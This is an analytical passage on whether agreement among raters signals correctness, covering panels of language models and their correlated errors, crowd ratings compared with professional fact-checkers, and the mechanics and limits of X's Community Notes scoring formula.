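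These results are good evidence against a large, dependable gain from polling, but they don't rule out a modest one. Three of the sets had 100 questions each and the expert-level set had 35. With 100 questions, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about eight points. On the factual questions, GPT-oss-20B was right 74% of the time on average and its majority answer was right 80% of the time. That gain could be luck in a test this small. The forecasting result is also weak because, as mentioned earlier, no comparison shows how predictable the events were.

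The expert-level result is even harder to interpret because the questions came from Humanity's Last Exam, which excluded questions that leading models of the time could answer. Single models were right on only 10% to 28% of these yes/no questions, far below the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers reversed the surprisingly popular rule's choices, they got 80% right. Almost any panel of similar models will look misguided on yes/no questions chosen because models get them wrong.

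Rozza and colleagues found a case where combining answers helped even without an answer key. Their nine models were tiny by current standards, with at most three billion parameters each, and answered 1,560 questions about school mathematics, science, common sense and academic subjects.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | About 63% |
| Average of each model's probabilities for the answers | About 71% |
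| The same, weighted by reliability estimated from agreement | 76.9% |
| Best single model | About 75% |

The reliability estimates came from a simplified Dawid-Skene model. Weights fitted using the correct answers did not do significantly better. Rozza and colleagues' method beat the best single model by only two points, and plain voting did much worse.

### Shared wrong answers

Votes fail when the models that are wrong choose the same wrong answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens, using public results on multiple-choice questions. On a set covering 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. On another set, covering 349 models and questions with up to ten options, they gave the same wrong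 answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One pair of models with no publicly known connection, one from Google and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

Some of this similarity could come from the questions, because exam writers try to make wrong options tempting. If 70% of mistaken answers go to one option and 15% to each of the other two, two mistaken models with nothing else in common will choose the same wrong answer 53.5% of the time (0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15²). But the reason wrong answers coincide makes little difference to someone relying on a vote.

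Kim and colleagues also show why it is risky to use one model's answers as an answer key. When they graded models against a judge model's answers, models less accurate than the judge scored too high because the mistakes they shared with it counted as correct, and more accurate models scored too low because some of their correct answers were marked wrong where the judge was mistaken.

The models in that study are more than a year old. The newest leading models in the tests described here, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, date from early 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them. If models' errors keep becoming more alike as accuracy rises, newer panels will make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes will be unanimous.

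### Controls with no right answer

A negative control is a test in which the effect under study can't occur, so any apparent effect must have another cause. A negative control for whether agreement indicates knowledge is a question nobody could know the answer to. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues generated 10,000 random 32-character strings, showed each one to several models and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed more often than expected by chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35.

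Kappa already corrects for how often each model uses each letter, so a shared bias toward one letter would not explain this agreement. The models must have tended to choose the same letter for the same string, perhaps because they responded to the same characters in it. Models can therefore agree without any relevant knowledge. The test can't show how much of the agreement on real questions arises this way, since models may rely on such habits only when they have no better basis for an answer.

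Bradley used a control closer to an ordinary exam, which removed the question and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose from the answer options alone. Over 1,200 tries for each of nine problems, the model still chose particular options much more often than others.

Researchers testing their own panels can add similar controls, such as questions about a toll in an invented city. They can also shuffle the verified answers among the items and recalculate AUROC. If AUROC stays well above 0.5, the score reflects something other than knowledge of each item. For example, if most claims are true and raters agree most readily when they say "true", agreement will seem to predict correctness even with shuffled answers.

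### Two panels that did well

In *Composition, Not Conversation*, Teja, Khan and colleagues (2026) used eleven open-weight models to judge whether AI answers to questions about images were right. Two people checked 400 of the verdicts without seeing the models' votes.

| Judges | Conversations | Majority matched the human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 111 | 99.1% |
| Split | 289 | 94.8% |
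| All | 400 | 96.0% |

The best single judge matched people 92.5% of the time, so voting helped. Only one of the 111 unanimous verdicts was wrong, but with a sample this small, the true error rate could be as high as about 5%.

Judging was much easier than answering the questions, because each judge only had to decide whether an answer meant the same thing as a reference answer. Some judges were still too lenient and others too strict, with acceptance rates ranging from 40% to 72%, and every judge favoured its own answers. A vote can cancel biases like these because the judges don't share them. If a reference answer were wrong, however, all eleven judges and the two people would probably mark answers by the same wrong standard.

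In *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026) showed Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini eye charts on which the letter E points left, right, up or down. They used the consumer apps in a fast mode and a slower "thinking" mode, and did not record the exact model version in every session. They took the most common answer across the whole pool as the consensus. The correlation between how often each model agreed with the consensus and its accuracy was 0.998.

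That correlation uses only eight averages, one for each model in each mode, so it shows that consensus identified which models and modes were more accurate, not which individual answers were right. The correlation is also almost guaranteed if the consensus is nearly always correct, because agreeing with it is then nearly the same as being right. The consensus was correct on most charts here, but there were only six charts of this type, and on four of them every letter pointed the same way. Each model also contributed to the consensus it was compared with, which raised the correlation slightly.

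Repeated answers from one model were a much poorer guide to correctness. Gemini in fast mode gave the same answer for every letter on 96% of the charts whose letters all pointed one way, but its accuracy over all the charts was only 43%. It often answered "right" whatever the letter's direction, while Claude's typical mistake was "down". Because different models made different mistakes, the right answer could still be the most common one across models.

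The judges and the chart readers were given all the information they needed, and many of their mistakes were unique to one model. Questions about Colombian law depend more on a model's existing knowledge, and when several models lacked the same knowledge, they tended to choose the same plausible but wrong answer. A panel that does well at comparing answers with a key may therefore do much worse without one.

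### Training on consensus

If agreement predicts correctness, training a model on its own consensus answers might improve it. Khanbayov and Kurban tried this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For each of 250 chart questions, they treated the model's most common answer across the eight drawings as correct and trained the model to give it. They then tested the model on the same questions and on 100 others about two chart types excluded from training.

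In all five repeats of the experiment, the accuracy of the model's majority answer fell. It fell by 4 to 21 percentage points on the types of chart used in training and by 10 to 27 points on other types, while the model's answers on those other types agreed with each other more. Where the majority answer had been wrong, training made the model repeat the mistake more consistently.

An earlier study using ordinary photographs reported gains from similar training on nine benchmarks, so the method doesn't always make results worse. It should work better where the majority is already usually right, but a researcher can't confirm that the majority is right without verified answers.

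## Crowd ratings of disputed claims compared with fact-checkers

Social media companies have long relied on professional fact-checkers to decide which news stories are false or misleading. Fact-checkers are slow and expensive, and many people distrust them, so companies have also begun to use ordinary people's ratings. Researchers usually test those ratings against fact-checkers' verdicts. These verdicts are expert opinions, so it matters how much fact-checkers agree with one another.

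### How far professionals agree

Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021), in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*, had four journalists rate 368 news articles from 1 ("not misleading at all") to 7 ("false or extremely misleading"). The journalists, who had all just finished a selective mid-career fellowship, searched for evidence before rating. The average correlation between two journalists' ratings was 0.65, so one journalist's ratings account for only about 42% of the variation in another's. One of the four said they had too little information to judge 54 of the articles.

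Some of this disagreement probably comes from the question, because an article can contain several claims of differing accuracy and can mislead readers without stating anything false. Journalists might agree more on a single claim that they could check against a city's accounts. Only one of the four journalists had attended a fact-checking course, and four people are too few to represent the profession.

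Averaging journalists' ratings made them better at predicting another journalist's ratings. The correlation was 0.70 for the average of two journalists and 0.73 for the average of three. If all journalists are about equally reliable, even an infinitely large panel of them would reach only √0.65, or 0.81, because one journalist's quirks are unpredictable. A lay panel's correlation of 0.74 is therefore much better than it looks when compared with a perfect 1.

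### Why two studies seemed to disagree

Resnick and colleagues describe two earlier studies that came to different conclusions about lay panels. Jennifer Allen and colleagues (2021) showed laypeople the headlines and opening lines of 207 articles and found that the average lay rating did better than a single fact-checker. William Godel and colleagues (2021) had people rate articles within three days of publication. A majority vote of 25 laypeople matched the most common verdict of a panel of journalists on 62% of 135 articles, while a single journalist matched it on 69%.

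Part of the explanation is that the lay panel had an easier target. Allen and colleagues scored it against the average of three fact-checkers, but scored a single fact-checker against one other. Averaging partly cancels out the fact-checkers' individual quirks.

To see how much this matters, suppose that professionals' ratings have a correlation of 0.65 with one another, and that a lay panel's average has a correlation of 0.62 with any one of them. The lay panel is slightly worse than a professional at predicting another professional. Its correlation with the average of three is:

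0.62 × √(3 / (1 + 2 × 0.65)) = 0.71

The lay panel's 0.71 is higher than the professional's 0.65, but the comparison isn't fair. Scoring both against the average of three would raise both figures and leave the professional ahead. In their appendix, Allen and colleagues scored both against one fact-checker, and a panel of fifty laypeople did slightly worse than another fact-checker.

The result from Godel and colleagues is also uncertain. With 135 articles, each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points, so the seven-point difference could easily be chance. They also scored the single journalist against a smaller panel, because the panel had to exclude that journalist, and this could have shifted the score in either direction.

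### What searching for evidence changed

Resnick and colleagues used articles from both studies and scored every panel against one journalist who was not on it. They recruited lay raters from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each article got 54 ratings under each of three conditions, with equal numbers from liberals, moderates and conservatives. One group of raters only read the article. A second group also had to search for evidence and submit the best link they found. A third group instead reviewed links that the second group had found, including those most popular with liberals and with conservatives.

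The table shows rater equivalence, the number of lay raters whose average rating predicted a journalist's rating as well as one, two or three other journalists did. The last column gives the correlation between the average liberal and average conservative ratings.

| What lay raters did | Equal to one journalist | Equal to two | Equal to three | Liberals and conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the article | 7.7 | More than 54 | More than 54 | 0.82 |
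| Searched for evidence | 3.4 | 7.1 | 15.2 | 0.88 |
| Reviewed others' links | 3.8 | 13.6 | More than 54 | 0.90 |

Searching for evidence made a large difference. Sixteen people who had each searched did at least as well as three journalists, while 54 people who had only read the article did worse than two journalists.

Liberals and conservatives agreed most when they reviewed shared links, but large panels of these reviewers predicted the journalists' judgments less well than large panels of people who searched for evidence. Individually, reviewers and searchers did about equally well. The reviewers' panels probably did worse because people who see the same few links make the same mistakes.

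Searching may have helped partly because the people who agreed to do it were more diligent to begin with. Only 28% of those assigned to search passed the qualification stage, compared with 41% of those who only had to read. Lay panels also did worse on political articles. On 109 of these, about 15 searchers matched two journalists, but all 54 together did not match three journalists. Most people rated the articles weeks or months after publication, when a search could find corrections that did not exist on the first day.

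Large panels do well partly because averaging reduces individual noise, though not shared mistakes. The ratings of two individual searchers had a correlation of only 0.47, but the average ratings of two groups of eighteen had a correlation of 0.94. The comparisons with fact-checkers therefore don't show that sixteen laypeople are better than three journalists at finding the truth.

The journalists may have had shared leanings too. About seven liberal searchers were enough to match three journalists, while eighteen conservative searchers could not match two. Either the liberals were better at judging the articles, or they and the journalists leaned the same way. Resnick and colleagues say their data cannot distinguish between these explanations, because nobody had verified answers. (Facebook paid for the study, and Resnick had been a paid consultant to the company.)

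### How Community Notes scores a note

Community Notes uses lay ratings on a much larger scale. Volunteers on X write short notes correcting or adding context to posts, and other volunteers rate each note "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful". The project began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter, and a note then needed "helpful" ratings from 84% of its raters. A large group with one political outlook could meet that threshold alone. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022), written by Twitter staff, describes the score that replaced it.

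The ratings count as 1, 0.5 and 0. The program predicts the rating that user u gives to note n as a sum:

Predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how much more generous this rater is than others. The rater's viewpoint, f_u, and the note's, f_n, are positions on the same line. Their product is positive when both are on the same side of zero and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note's own term, i_n, measures support beyond what generosity and viewpoint explain.

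Nobody tells the program anyone's politics. It works out all these numbers at once from the ratings, by making this total as small as possible:

Σ (rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (μ² + Σ i_u² + Σ i_n²) + 0.03 × (Σ f_u² + Σ f_n²)

The first part measures prediction error. The rest penalises large values, with a penalty five times as heavy on the note's own term as on the viewpoint terms. The program therefore attributes as much of the ratings as it can to viewpoint before attributing any to general support for the note.

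Suppose two notes appear under a post about the toll's revenue. The raters are drivers, who have a viewpoint of 1, and non-drivers, who have a viewpoint of −1. Let μ be 0.3, assume all raters are equally generous, and ignore the penalties for now.

| | Drivers who say "helpful" | Non-drivers who say "helpful" | Share "helpful" | f_n | i_n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 9 of 9 | 0 of 1 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.2 |
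| Note B | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0 | 0.5 |

For note A, the drivers' average rating is 1 and the non-driver's is 0:

0.3 + i_n + f_n = 1

0.3 + i_n − f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives 0.6 + 2 × i_n = 1, so i_n is 0.2 and f_n is 0.5. For note B, both averages are 0.8, so f_n is 0 and i_n is 0.5. The old 84% rule would have published note A and held back note B, but the new score ranks note B higher. Adding another hundred drivers who approve of note A would leave its i_n at 0.2.

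X's help page says only that a note appears if "enough contributors from different points of view" find it helpful. According to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), the main version of the score requires the note's own term to be at least 0.40 and its position to be less than 0.5 from the centre. The note must also meet other conditions, such as a minimum surplus of "helpful" ratings over "not helpful" ones. X also runs other versions of the score for newer regions, smaller languages and certain topics, and since late 2025 another model has been able to publish notes with fewer ratings.

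The penalties also make the threshold a test of how many people have rated the note. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on i_n works like about nine extra ratings showing no support at all. With ten ratings, note B's term would therefore be:

0.5 × 10 / (10 + 8.97) = 0.26

It would take 36 ratings of the same kind to bring the term up to 0.40.

The 0.40 is not the probability that the note is accurate, and nobody fitted it to verified answers. If drivers and non-drivers had all read the misleading announcement about road repairs, a note repeating it could score as high as note B.

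Volunteers may also write notes saying that a post is not misleading, but according to *Fact-check?* (2026), these cannot be published because they cannot reach "helpful" status, however people rate them. Twitter stopped giving them any status for a time in 2022 because raters often objected that the post did not need a note. If a post has no published note, volunteers may therefore have checked it and found it correct, or nobody may have looked at it.

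### Helpfulness and readers' beliefs

Wojcik and colleagues tested the score by surveying Twitter users who were not taking part in the project. One group saw a potentially misleading tweet alone, a second saw it with a note, and a third saw both and said whether the note was helpful. In the April 2022 survey, 64% said the notes selected by the score were helpful, including nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans.

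The comparison with the old rule comes from a survey in December 2021. Democrats rated notes chosen by the new score about 3 percentage points more helpful than the alternatives, and Republicans rated them about 10 points more helpful. Seeing a note chosen by the new score made people 41% less likely to agree with the tweet's main claim, compared with 22% for the old rule. But the researchers had used this survey to choose among scoring methods, so the new score's results may be partly due to luck. In an April survey with new notes, the reduction was 26%, which is still sizeable, and did not differ significantly between the parties. That survey included only notes that scored highly under the new method, so it could not show whether the new score still outperformed the old rule.

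Notes made people less likely to agree with a tweet's claim, but had no significant effect when people were asked whether the tweet was "accurate". Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept that a specific claim is wrong but still call the tweet accurate because they think it expresses a larger truth. In a separate experiment during ordinary use of Twitter, people who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the tweets.

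The researchers call notes that change beliefs in this way "objectively informative", but the surveys did not measure whether the notes were accurate. A persuasive false note under a true tweet would also reduce agreement with the tweet.

### Accuracy of the notes that appear

Laprevotte cites an audit by Matthew Allen and colleagues (2024) in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about covid vaccines to be accurate. Laprevotte also cites a study which found that notes matched fact-checkers' conclusions far more often than they contradicted them.

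The 98% is reassuring about those notes, but notes on breaking news may be less accurate, because vaccine safety has an unusually large research literature to cite. The figure also doesn't measure how well the score separates accurate notes from inaccurate ones. If 98% of the unpublished vaccine notes were accurate too, the accuracy would come from the people who write notes and not from the score. To test this, auditors would have to judge published and unpublished notes without knowing which were which.

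Agreement with fact-checkers is also weaker evidence if note writers get their information from fact-checkers. Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?*, examined the links in 664,000 English notes on misleading posts. At least 5% of the notes linked to a fact-checking source, as did 7% of those rated helpful and 1% of those rated not helpful. Notes on posts connected with a wider conspiracy theory or narrative were about twice as likely to cite fact-checkers.

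Researchers disagree about how much notes rely on professional fact-checkers. Borenstein and colleagues conclude that successful notes rely on them "heavily", while *Community Notes* (Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo, 2025), a study of notes in many languages, calls the reliance minimal. "Heavily" seems too strong when 93% of helpful notes contain no link to a fact-checker, though some writers may have learned of a correction from a fact-checker and then linked to the original document. Notes probably depend on fact-checkers most for complicated claims that a volunteer would struggle to check alone. This dependence may become a practical problem because Meta, whose payments have been a major source of income for fact-checkers, is replacing its American fact-checking partnerships with a similar notes system.

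### Accurate notes that never appear

Wojcik and colleagues set a high bar for showing notes because they thought showing a bad note was worse than missing a good one, so few notes appear. Laprevotte puts the share at 9% and the average delay at 26 hours after the post, by which time most of its eventual viewers have already seen it.

The best-known estimate of how often accurate notes go unshown comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (2024). As Stewart and colleagues report, it found that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation did not get enough agreement to appear. The Center campaigns for platforms to act more firmly against misinformation, and X had sued it in 2023 over its earlier research, so it had an interest in finding fault. It also decided which notes counted as accurate. Still, the finding fits the score's design, since one side may reject a correct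 note about a disputed election result.

The 74% of accurate notes that went unpublished does not show that the score is biased against accurate notes. In 2026 data covering all years of the project, X had published only about 7% of notes on elections. If it published 26% of the accurate ones, they were considerably more likely to appear than election notes in general. The two samples differ too much for a firm comparison, but both figures could be right, since accurate notes may have a better chance of being published even if most are not.

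Many notes have too few ratings. Laprevotte looked at about 530,000 notes that met the main score's other conditions but scored below 0.40. About a third had enough average support and needed only more ratings of the same kind, but 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established raters after the first day.

Laprevotte also tested a looser rule, which publishes a note if its support on both sides is at least as strong as that of five notes X has already published. It would have added nearly 36,000 notes over about ten months. X sometimes shows raters notes at random, which avoids the bias from people choosing what to rate. In those ratings, 86% of the verdicts on the added notes were "helpful", compared with 87% for the notes that only X's rule published and 91% for all the notes X published. So X could publish many more notes that raters find about as helpful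 as some it publishes now. The test again measured helpfulness, so we don't know whether the added notes are equally accurate.

### More than one kind of disagreement

The formula places everyone on a single line, which works well if people split the same way on most topics. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) tested this by refitting the main model to 212.9 million ratings of 2.33 million notes, then giving each rater and note a second position and checking whether this improved predictions of ratings held back from the fit.

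Adding a second line reduced the typical error by 6%, while adding a third reduced it by only 0.3%. The first line separates left from right. The researchers interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press, because notes on covid and Ukraine lie furthest out on it. The second line does seem to capture something about the raters. When the researchers estimated raters' positions without using any ratings of notes on covid or Ukraine, those positions still helped predict how the same people rated notes on both subjects.

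Andreou and Sirivianos then looked at notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right. X had published 71.5% of the fifth that divided people least along the second line of disagreement, and 11.7% of the fifth that divided them most. A vaccine note that both left-wing and right-wing readers accept may therefore stay hidden because people who distrust health agencies reject it.

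Adding a second line to the formula would not get these notes published, because their own term, i_n, was low in both versions of the model. Some of them may be less helpful. X would also have to decide what counts as agreement between different viewpoints, which Andreou and Sirivianos leave open. Requiring support across both lines would be stricter than the present rule, and accepting support across either would be more lenient. On vaccines, the lenient rule would publish more notes that cite health agencies, but also notes that attack them, if left and right liked those equally. Only a check of the notes' accuracy could show which rule does better.

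### Raters who respond to the score

Raters know about the score, and it affects what they are allowed to do. New volunteers can only rate notes at first. They earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the status a note eventually receives. This rewards them for predicting the outcome, which may differ from what they think of the note. The 2022 version of the score also dropped raters who had matched the provisional outcome less than 66% of the time. Like Aroyo and Welty's check on raters, this filter could remove well-informed dissenters as well as careless raters.

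*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compared raters' behaviour before and after the new score replaced the 84% rule at the end of February 2022. Raters became less neatly divided into two opposing camps, with the measure of division falling from 0.74 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is a perfect division, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%.

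The new score may have caused this, since a banner on the rating page told people that majority rule had ended. But the project was also growing and the news was changing, and Bertani and colleagues say their data cannot establish the cause. Still, the pattern held among people who took part in both periods. Raters may have become more critical because "not helpful" is an easier way to earn credit. One obvious flaw justifies it, while "helpful" requires checking the sources.

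Less division among raters did not clearly mean better notes. Ten outside evaluators judged 80 notes from each period. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 against 15.5), but the difference could be due to chance.

Some people try to influence the score directly. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes* describes a user who asked more than 160,000 Telegram followers to rate a published note on one of the user's posts "not helpful". The note lost its published status about a day later. The journalists found at least twenty other similar appeals from that channel and one other. Notes can also lose their status through ordinary ratings, so the timing does not prove that the appeal worked. But a later reader who saw only that the note "needs more ratings" could not tell whether the cause was an organised campaign or honest disagreement.
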